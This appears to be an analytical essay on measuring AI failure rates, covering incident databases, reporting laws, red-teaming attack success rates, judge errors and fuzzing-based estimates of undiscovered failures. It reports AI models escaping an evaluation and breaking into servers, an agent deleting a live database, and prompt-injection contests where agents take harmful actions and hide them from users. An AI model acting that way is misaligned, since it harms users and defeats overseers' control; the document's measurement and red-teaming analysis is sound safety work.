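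The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. The researchers compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, all of which involve an attacker who plants instructions. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as an agent deleting a company's live database. One such record is enough to show that the tests omit a real kind of failure, even if many others went unreported.

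### Twelve entries and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, compared with two from 2024. Because most harmful conversations never become public, they also estimated the number of such conversations among Americans who sought support, mainly using figures that OpenAI had published.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To apply this rate to all chatbots, the researchers estimated how many Americans used one each week. For January 2024, they took 18 percent of ChatGPT's 140 million weekly users as the American share and divided that by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, about 75 percent. This gives 34 million people, about 51,000 of whom would have such conversations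 each week at the 0.15 percent rate. By December 2025, the estimate had grown to 243 million Americans, or about 365,000 people having such conversations each week.

They then multiplied by the share of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They inferred from OpenAI's tests of successive models that this share was 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

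| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| estimated conversations with people seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| estimated conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| share with undesired responses | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose, but their share of use fell. The researchers assigned rough margins of error to each estimate and calculated a 59 percent chance that this pattern was real. They calculated a 10 percent chance that the share had risen and a 32 percent chance that the changes were too small to classify.

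Dividing 12 by 4 million would not give the reporting probability, because one entry may describe a person's death after months of conversations, and each of those months could add several conversations to the estimate. Also, only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people. Three were safety tests, and the other three were general accounts of a problem.

One of these general accounts was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation. That entry and another about chatbot characters raised the number of harms that the researchers' software found in the database from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Users who show signs of suicidal ideation have not necessarily received a bad answer, so the 2025 count isn't a safe lower limit on actual harm, although the paper treats database counts as one. The count also only weakly confirms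 that harm increased, because it and the main estimate both rely on OpenAI's disclosures.

The estimate of bad responses is also weak because OpenAI measured them in what it called challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, while the researchers applied the results to all conversations in which people sought support. A chatbot probably does better in easier conversations. Suppose a tenth of conversations are challenging, and the chatbot responds badly in 6 percent of the others, whichever model it uses. The overall share of bad responses would then fall from 11.4 percent under the oldest models to 6.2 percent under the newest. This is a 46 percent drop, compared with 87 percent in the challenging conversations alone. The total number of harmful conversations would also be far below 4 million.

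The calculation applies the 0.15 percent figure, which one company reported for one month, to every company over two years. The tripling of relevant conversations therefore reflects only growth in the estimated number of users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots during those years, the true increase was larger. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications and describe their confidence as medium.

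### Do stable biases cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than the figures behind them, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. This is correct as algebra. Writing each change as the later value divided by the earlier one,

change in reports = change in exposure × change in failure rate × change in reporting probability

Reporting bias cancels out of a comparison between two periods only if the probability that a failure gets reported is the same in both. In the case study, database entries rose sixfold while estimated exposure rose threefold, so entries per unit of exposure doubled. If the reporting probability stayed the same, the failure rate doubled. If the reporting probability also doubled, the failure rate didn't change.

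The paper's estimates suggest that reporting changed. If harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million and the probability of reporting stayed the same, the database should have gone from two entries to about three, but it had 12. Each estimated harmful conversation produced 3.6 times as many entries in 2025 as in 2024. Counting only individual cases, the increase is 1.8-fold, which chance alone could explain with so few cases. The paper's classification doesn't depend on these entries, but anyone using them to measure a trend would have to explain why they rose faster than the estimated number of harmful conversations.

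Errors in the larger estimate may not cancel either. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80 to 60 percent over the two years, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so assumptions about other chatbots mattered more in the second year. Suppose users of other chatbots were three times as likely as ChatGPT users to discuss suicide throughout the period, perhaps because some of those chatbots are designed as companions. The average across all users would then be 1.4 times ChatGPT's figure at the start and 1.8 times at the end, and exposure would have grown by a factor 29 percent larger than estimated.

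Kumar and colleagues write that changes in media attention, regulation, the adoption of AI products and researchers' tools affect their counts. Drug regulators have seen how much such factors can change the number of reports. In *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009), Faasse, Cundy and Petrie describe a thyroid medicine in New Zealand that had produced 14 reports of side effects in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients and the media covered patients' complaints, more than 1,400 reports arrived in 18 months, about 2,000 times as many per month. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but it is hardly plausible that side effects themselves increased that much.

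Editors' schedules also affect the trends in incident databases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026, and notes that they did not all happen in those months. A count by entry date therefore partly reflects how fast editors work. Counting by event date instead makes the latest months look safer than they were, because editors haven't yet added some of their incidents.

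Exposure is also changing quickly. Business spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). If use grew as fast as spending, incidents could have more than quadrupled without any increase in the rate per use.

### Legal thresholds as selection rules

Under a reporting law, a written rule determines which incidents are recorded, rather than the choices of journalists. If every qualifying incident is detected and reported, the authorities have a complete count of them. Incidents below the law's threshold have a reporting probability of zero, as do failures that no user can detect.

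The EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of "serious" excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

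California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers incidents that kill or injure someone, catastrophic harm, and dangerously deceptive behavior by a model outside an evaluation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to only a handful of developers and does not require them to disclose incidents to the public. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

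OpenAI's models left an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's servers in an attack involving about 700 agents. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta or the hijacked German website. If the state received no reports in 2026, there could have been no escapes or dozens.

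It would also be consistent with companies failing to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't check because they can't see the reports or the incidents that should have led to them.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The same attack was not reportable in California, so a comparison of official incident counts would make AI in Europe look less safe, although the models and their behavior were identical.

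GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. On November 18, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, but these are not yet law (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

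A lower reporting threshold would reveal more failures, but counts from before and after the change would not be comparable. Suppose developers have 10 incidents a year that qualify under the present rule and 200 that would qualify under a wider one. The official count would rise from 10 to 200 in the first year without any change in the models. If developers had to state whether each incident would have met the old threshold, the state could still compare the number that did with earlier years. To calculate a failure rate, it would also need a measure of exposure, such as the number of test runs in which an escape was possible.

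Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymous database modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation system is a respected source of lessons about what can go wrong, but Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA itself says the reports can't show the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. Anonymity may encourage people to report, but the number of unreported incidents would still be unknown.

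### How few incidents reach investors

Securities law has a different threshold. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose certain information if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measured how many known AI incidents appear in company filings.

Researchers took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents in these filings, or 1.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0.4 to 3.3 percent). For three others, they mentioned a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence. For 278, they discussed the same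 kind of technology or harm in general terms but did not mention the incident.

The incidents that appeared in filings tended to have a large financial cost or a formal legal consequence. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. Severity of harm had no detectable effect on whether an incident was disclosed, but seven disclosures in total are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones appeared in filings.

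The researchers checked their search by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents they had classified as undisclosed. They found no missed disclosures, which makes a miss rate above about 7 percent unlikely. They did not search earnings calls, company blogs or press releases outside the filings, so a company may have discussed an incident there. They also do not claim that any company broke the law, because an incident can harm someone without being material to investors.

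The 1.3 percent figure is the share of matched incidents in the AI Incident Database that also appeared in company filings. Dividing the four incidents found in filings by 0.013 gives about 307, which is the number of matched incidents, not the number that happened. Failures that companies kept internal are missing from both the database and the filings, so Chincholikar and Chawla can't say whether companies disclose more or less than 1.3 percent of all their AI incidents.

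### Lessons from drugs and cars

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Researchers have measured how incomplete these reports are by searching sources such as medical records more thoroughly for side effects and checking how many had reached the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. Across the studies, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

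Multiplying the number of reports by a typical correction factor is therefore unreliable. If a regulator has 1,000 reports, the median under-reporting rate implies about 17,000 side effects, but the ends of that middle range imply 5,600 and 50,000. Counting only severe cases doesn't always help. In some studies of general practice, under-reporting was lower for serious side effects, at 80 percent, but in several hospital studies it was still 95 percent.

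Regulators often use disproportionality analysis, which looks for combinations of drug and side effect that stand out, instead of estimating a rate. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports that mention a certain side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed investigating a combination if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test shows that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Their method flagged 481 combinations among 15 new drugs in Britain. About 70 percent were already known side effects, 13 percent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17 percent needed further investigation.

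The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose a database has 200 reports about one chatbot, 40 of them about self-harm, and 1,000 reports about all other chatbots, 50 of them about self-harm. The shares are 20 and 5 percent, so the ratio is 4. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use each chatbot. If the first chatbot's users are twice as likely to report every kind of problem, the ratio stays the same.

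But the ratio compares shares of reports, so it can rise when other failures become rarer. If the developer fixes half of the first chatbot's other problems, the ratio rises to 6.7 even if self-harm cases don't increase. News coverage can also raise the ratio if it makes people more likely to report self-harm cases involving that chatbot than its other failures. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but a product with a low ratio isn't necessarily safe.

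Exposure is much easier to measure for cars. Companies can count the miles their driverless cars travel, and an order from the US road-safety agency NHTSA requires them to report crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles, and in February 2026 that they had driven more than 200 million. Analysts can therefore divide crashes by miles to get a rate that doesn't rise just because the cars drive more.

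Under-reporting also distorts comparisons between these cars and human drivers. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., NHTSA, 2023) estimated that the police receive no report of about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries. Suppose human drivers and driverless cars both have 10 minor crashes per million miles. Police records would contain four of the human crashes, while a company that reported everything would list all 10, so the driverless cars would seem 2.5 times as dangerous. For injury crashes, they would seem about 1.5 times as dangerous.

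Comparing deaths avoids most of this bias because deaths are much harder to overlook, but they are also rare. The United States has recently had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about 2.4 per 200 million. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would still have about a 9 percent chance of driving 200 million miles without a death.

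## What an attack success rate measures

Testers who attack an AI system usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attack goals that a judge decides they achieved. People often read this as a failure rate with a known denominator, like crashes per mile for driverless cars.

Red teamers need only one verified example to show that a failure is possible. To show how often a particular attacker succeeds, they need a test designed around that attacker. Red teaming can't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, however many attacks the testers try.

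### What one example proves

Suppose a tester gets a customer-service agent to reveal another customer's address. If the log is genuine and the address is real, this shows that the agent can leak addresses, even if every other tester fails to make it do so. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of result an "existence proof" and exempts it from its criticism of success rates. Such a result can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to measure.

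The example must be a real failure, and it shows only what can happen under the conditions of the test. If the testers got the model to leak an address after switching off a filter that protects paying customers, they haven't shown that the product can leak one with the filter on.

When red teamers find no failures, that proves much less. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that an exercise can't show that a system is free of harms its participants were never told to look for.

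### What defines the rate

A success rate is an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask what it is an estimate of. They define the estimand, the exact quantity that the testers mean to measure, in three parts:

- The goal distribution sets out which harmful requests count and how often each one comes up.
- The success criteria determine which responses are failures.
- The attack conditions cover what the attacker knows, which methods are allowed, and how much time or money the attacker can spend.

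Two success rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare their estimands and each rate measures its own estimand accurately.

Published tests often go wrong at the first part. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, and found high success rates even without an attack technique. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering the other two would not violate it. If a model answers all ten, the attack success rate is 100 percent, even though the model may have violated the policy only once.

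### One try or many

Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack achieved 89 percent of its goals, compared with 31 percent for an established method. But for their attack, they collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method produced one response per request.

The difference matters because of simple arithmetic. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one fixed query produces a given behavior when the model answers it once. If the answers are independent,

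chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With an elicitation probability of 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent. The same model would look very safe in a test with one try per goal and very vulnerable in a test with 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect on two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings, which controlled how much the responses varied. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the responses became more varied. With more variation, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, while others became less likely to work. These changes roughly canceled out in the single-try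 average, but a request with a small chance of working on one try has a much larger chance of working at least once in 49.

They then asked one of the models Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, 50 times each, without any attack technique. The success rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for one try on the same model, and 0.88 for the best of 17 attack methods, with around 50 tries each. The comparison is approximate because the judges were not identical, but much of the attack methods' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

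Converting a success rate for one try into a rate for many tries requires knowing how the elicitation probability varies between requests. The table shows three sets of requests with the same average probability.

| Elicitation probabilities | One try | Best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every request | 20% | over 99.9% |
| mostly low, with a few high | 20% | 66% |
| 100% for a fifth of requests, zero for the rest | 20% | 20% |

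The middle row uses a formula from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). The formula assumes that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. With the curve chosen here, about a third of requests succeed less than 1 percent of the time, and about a sixth succeed more than half the time.

The number of tries can also change which attack seems best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on one model. The first attack led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 after they changed the number and arrangement of tries.

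### When the judge is wrong

Somebody also has to apply the success criteria. Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so the judge is usually a program or another language model. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for one try per goal,

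expected success rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, half of the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of the responses from each. Yet the expected measured success rate is 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second. Against the first, the judge recognizes 76 percent of real successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of failed attempts as successes. Against the second, it recognizes 90 percent and wrongly counts 30 percent. Anyone who compared the two scores would conclude that the first system is safer, although only the judge's mistakes differ.

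False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks on the second system truly succeeded 1 percent of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the expected score would be about 31 percent.

Real judges can be worse than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human verdicts on 596 responses. For every 100 responses that people considered harmful, a classifier trained for the task flagged about 117, including some that were harmless. The least sensitive of three general-purpose language models flagged six or seven. Testing a judge once may not be enough, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that good performance on ordinary harmful text may not carry over to the distorted text that attacks can produce.

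Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme example. One family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when a program counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but in only four when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the three models they had attacked and found that 31 merely restated the request, so those 31 would not serve as existence proofs.

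More tries produce more false alarms as well as more real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, a model that never fails will still appear to fail on about 63 percent of goals after 100 tries at each. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests once and then 100 times, without using any attack. With one try, neither judge counted any successes. With 100, the program that checks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, and the language model judge counted half. One researcher read the responses informally and counted about 42 percent of the requests as successes. By that reading, the repeated tries produced real failures, but fewer than half as many as the refusal-phrase program counted.

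Some judges also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the response harmful ten times in a row, and success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. Removing the judge's randomness eliminated the drop. Requiring unanimity makes results easier to reproduce, but not necessarily correct. If a judge recognizes a real success 95 percent of the time, independently on each reading, it will recognize that success ten times in a row only 60 percent of the time. A judge with no randomness can also make the same mistake every time.

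### How the search shapes the result

An attack success rate depends on what the testers try, even if every response is judged correctly. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. They then gave a language model 45 sets of instructions, based on five real ones, and had it attack five models, including a copy of itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not.

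The examples may not explain the whole gap, because the instructions that included them came from different originals than those that didn't, and differed in other ways. The researchers did vary the type of harm directly, and they estimated that it shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as the choice of model under attack (1.31). Many published exercises don't disclose their instructions, and Feffer and colleagues call a success rate reported without them "uninterpretable".

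The effect is larger when testers learn from earlier results. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing the same model, Kimi K2.6. In static replay, the model received stored prompts unchanged. In adaptive search, a second model wrote the tests, a third judged the answers, and the results guided what to test next. Seven models were tried in each of these two roles, for 49 combinations.

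| Method | Failure rate across judges and test writers |
|---|---|
| static replay | 0% to 5.5% |
| adaptive search | 8.1% to 77% |

The model under test was the same throughout. The choice of test writer accounted for 74 percent of the variation among the 49 adaptive results, and the choice of judge for about 6 percent. The rest came from particular pairings of writer and judge or from chance, which can't be separated with only one run per pairing.

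Adaptive search finds more failures partly because it returns to areas where it has already found some. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every risk category and found no failures. The 13th test found the first one, and the search then began to concentrate on weak spots. Of the 87 tests after the initial 12, 58 went to the two weakest categories. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it means the failure rate partly measures how the search distributed its tests. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

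Running the search for longer doesn't solve this. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the average rate across the seven judges was 57.7 percent after 225 tests and 57.8 percent after 285. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimates had stabilized. But the rates for individual judges had settled between 27.7 and 77 percent. As with Meng's large surveys, more data made each figure steadier but no closer to the rate in ordinary use.

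### Why reweighting does not give a deployment rate

Suppose an assistant fails on 40 percent of test prompts about medicine and 2 percent of the rest. The measured failure rate will be 21 percent if half the prompts in a search are about medicine, and 36 percent if nine tenths are. If only 1 percent of ordinary conversations concern medicine, reweighting either result to match that share gives 2.4 percent.

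Reweighting the attack success rate to match the topics users ask about would give the deployment rate if testers' prompts within each topic, such as medicine, resembled users' questions. But an experienced tester looking for trouble may choose a wording on a hunch, or because a similar one worked last week, and nobody records the reason. Selection within each topic is therefore non-ignorable, meaning that it depends on unrecorded factors related to whether the model fails.

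Recording more features would not be enough. The correct weight for a prompt is its frequency in ordinary use divided by its frequency in the tests. Many successful attacks are strange texts that no ordinary user would send, so their weight is practically zero. Most ordinary questions never appear in the tests, so weighting can't account for them. A red team could find 1,000 ways to make the assistant give dangerous medical advice and still have no evidence about how often it gets an ordinary question about headaches wrong.

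### Why attempts are not exposure

The number of attempts can't serve as the exposure either, because it depends on when testers stop. Suppose one attack works on half of all tries and another on one try in 100. A tester who repeats each attack until it succeeds will need, on average, two tries for the first and 100 for the second. That is two successes in about 102 attempts, or 2 percent, although the average elicitation probability of the two attacks is about 25 percent. If the tester instead earns a prize for every success and keeps repeating the easy attack, the success rate for the same model and attacks will approach 50 percent.

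Public competitions show how much an attack success rate depends on its denominator. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan invited people to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid this from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

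Recorded successes were 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it, so they had already dropped most of the attempts they thought had failed. Any success they overlooked counted as a failure.

The results for the most and least resistant models vary even more with what the percentage counts.

| What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
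|---|---|---|
| attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| harmful behaviors that someone achieved at least once | 35% | 100% |
| attacks that succeeded when rerun from a set of past successes | 2.5% | 45% |

The rates in the last row are higher than those in the first because every attack in the set had already worked against at least one model. Some attacks still failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked against.

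Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The organizers hid the models' names and varied which one appeared first. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rate had no clear relationship to the number of attackers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore argue that the ranking mostly reflects the models, which is plausible for differences as large as 0.5 versus 8.5 percent. But they warn against using the percentages to measure how secure the models are in deployment.

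They also describe the percentages as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attempt at this kind of attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before planting their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages few real attackers would have. The organizers had also asked for some providers' extra filters to be turned off. But calling the percentages an upper bound assumes that real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the participants.

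### Attackers search too

Real attackers also choose inputs that they expect to work, watch what happens and try again. If a company wants to know whether a thief could make its shopping agent spend a customer's money, it needs the success rate of a red team that behaves like a thief, not the failure rate among honest customers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes in an earlier Gray Swan competition, a success rate of roughly 3.4 percent. Yet participants produced every target behavior in every model at least once. Zou and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is concerning because one successful attack can compromise an entire system. The 3.4 percent figure understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

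If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 1,000. But attempts differ in their chance of success. In the later competition, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times and still failed to produce 24 of the 37 behaviors. A developer who cares about one behavior should measure the success rate for that behavior over as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

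A success rate can also track progress against a fixed attacker. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which an attacker could make repeated attempts to mislead an agent that was using a web browser. The attacker succeeded in 49.36 percent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 percent against Sonnet 4.6. If the scenarios, methods, number of tries and judge were the same, the drop is good evidence that the newer model resists that attacker far better.

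An attack success rate is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods. The same paper describes 40 attempts to reproduce published attacks on leading models with handwritten text, all of which failed. The reported success rates of some of the original attacks were above 50 percent, though often against older models. The paper suggests that an attack's exact wording, which automated search had found in some of the originals, matters more than the general technique. A success rate of zero for handwritten attacks may therefore be little evidence of how often attacks found by a search program would succeed.

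Gray Swan has repeated its later competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeated rounds keep the attacks up to date. But Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round, so a change in the success rate between rounds could come from the models, the scenarios or the participants.

To get from a success rate to a deployment rate, a developer would also need to know how often attacks happen:

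failure rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of uses that involve an attack, s is the success rate of those attacks, and u is the failure rate when nobody is attacking. Suppose an agent reads a million emails a month and 2 percent of attacks succeed. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack, about two attacks will succeed each month. If one in 100 does, about 200 will succeed. A red team can estimate s if real attackers resemble its testers and the rate counts single attempts, but its results contain no information about a or u. The value of a is also likely to change, since attackers who learn that a method works have a reason to use it more often.

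## Estimating the failures a search has not found

When a red team stops, the developer wants to know how many failures it missed. The testers' records can help estimate this if they include how often each failure turned up. If nearly every failure turned up many times, the testers have probably found most of what their methods can find, but if most turned up only once, there are probably many more.

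### Failures seen exactly once

The Good–Turing estimate quantifies this idea. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes.

Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from a large, fixed collection, and an assistant fails on 60 of them. The testers sort the 60 failures into 12 kinds. Six kinds occurred once, three occurred twice, and the other three account for the remaining 48 failures. The estimate is

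chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / prompts tried

This gives 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent. Among failures alone the figure is 6/60, so about one in ten further failures would be of a new kind.

This works because the testers could have drawn the same prompts in a different order. Whichever prompt came last would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other prompt had revealed that kind, which is true of six of the 1,000 prompts.

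The 0.6 percent is the combined probability of all the undiscovered kinds of failure. It could consist of six kinds that each occur on one prompt in 1,000, or of 6,000 kinds that each occur on one in a million. We can't tell from the data which is true, but we can estimate a minimum with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. It squares the number of kinds seen once, divides by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the number of kinds already found. This gives 12 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 18 kinds, so at least six are probably undiscovered.

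Ecologists use both formulas to estimate how many species they missed in a rainforest. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer tests software by generating millions of inputs and checking whether any cause a crash. Crashes are rare, so Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library and found no crashes.

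| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |
| time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The fuzzer was finding new paths about ten times more slowly on the second day, but someone who looked only at the last row would think it had sped up.

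The estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes the first crash. Böhme counted a crash as a new behavior even if it happened on a familiar path, so a first crash can't be more likely than a new behavior.

Chao's formula did less well in this example. After 12 hours it put the total at about 6,400 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The formula is a lower bound only on average, and only if the chance of finding each path stays the same.

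### Searches that learn from what they find

Most modern fuzzers change those chances as they run. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and makes further inputs by altering it. This makes some undiscovered paths much easier to reach, an effect Böhme calls adaptive bias.

Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and seen ten paths exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path is one in 100,000. It then happens to generate the code that a file must start with, and begins to alter that input. Now one input in 100 reaches a new path. After 100 more inputs there are about 11 paths seen once, but the estimate is only about one in 91,000 because it also counts the million earlier inputs.

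Böhme measured the effect on estimates of the total number of paths, using ten 100-hour runs on each of six programs. After one minute, the average estimate ranged from 90 percent too low for one program to seven times the correct figure for another. It came within 10 percent after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But Böhme's "correct" figure was the same formula's estimate at 100 hours, which could also be too low. For one of the two programs that took 48 hours, the results at that point implied about 9,900 paths, but the fuzzer found more than 10,800 when Böhme ran it for 800 hours.

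Discoveries can also seem to stop and then resume. In one run on the image library, the number of paths found stayed near 2,000 for days, then jumped to 2,500 after about 65 hours. A tester who stopped on the second day would have had good statistical grounds but would have missed a fifth of the paths.

Böhme concluded in 2018 that the bias shrinks as a search goes on. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the remaining chance of a new discovery in feedback-guided fuzzing. An engineer who trusts these estimates might stop a search that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

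They proposed two kinds of correction. The "reset" estimator uses only data collected since the fuzzer last saved a new input. The "mean local" estimator makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both on eight programs. The reset estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program, and typically by a factor of about 2,600. The mean local estimates were typically about 70 times too high, partly because the estimator assigns a high default value to inputs that the fuzzer has saved but barely used. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate, but an engineer who relied on it would keep testing long after reaching the target.

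Lee and Böhme also found a problem in fuzzing without feedback, where the standard estimate is usually too high. Each input runs many pieces of code, so a single input can add hundreds of pieces seen only once. In their example, the 100th input raises the number of such pieces from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of a discovery becomes 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that run at least one piece of code no other input runs. Three of the 100 inputs do, which gives an estimate of 3 percent. The same change reduced the typical error of the mean local estimates from a factor of 70 to about 33.

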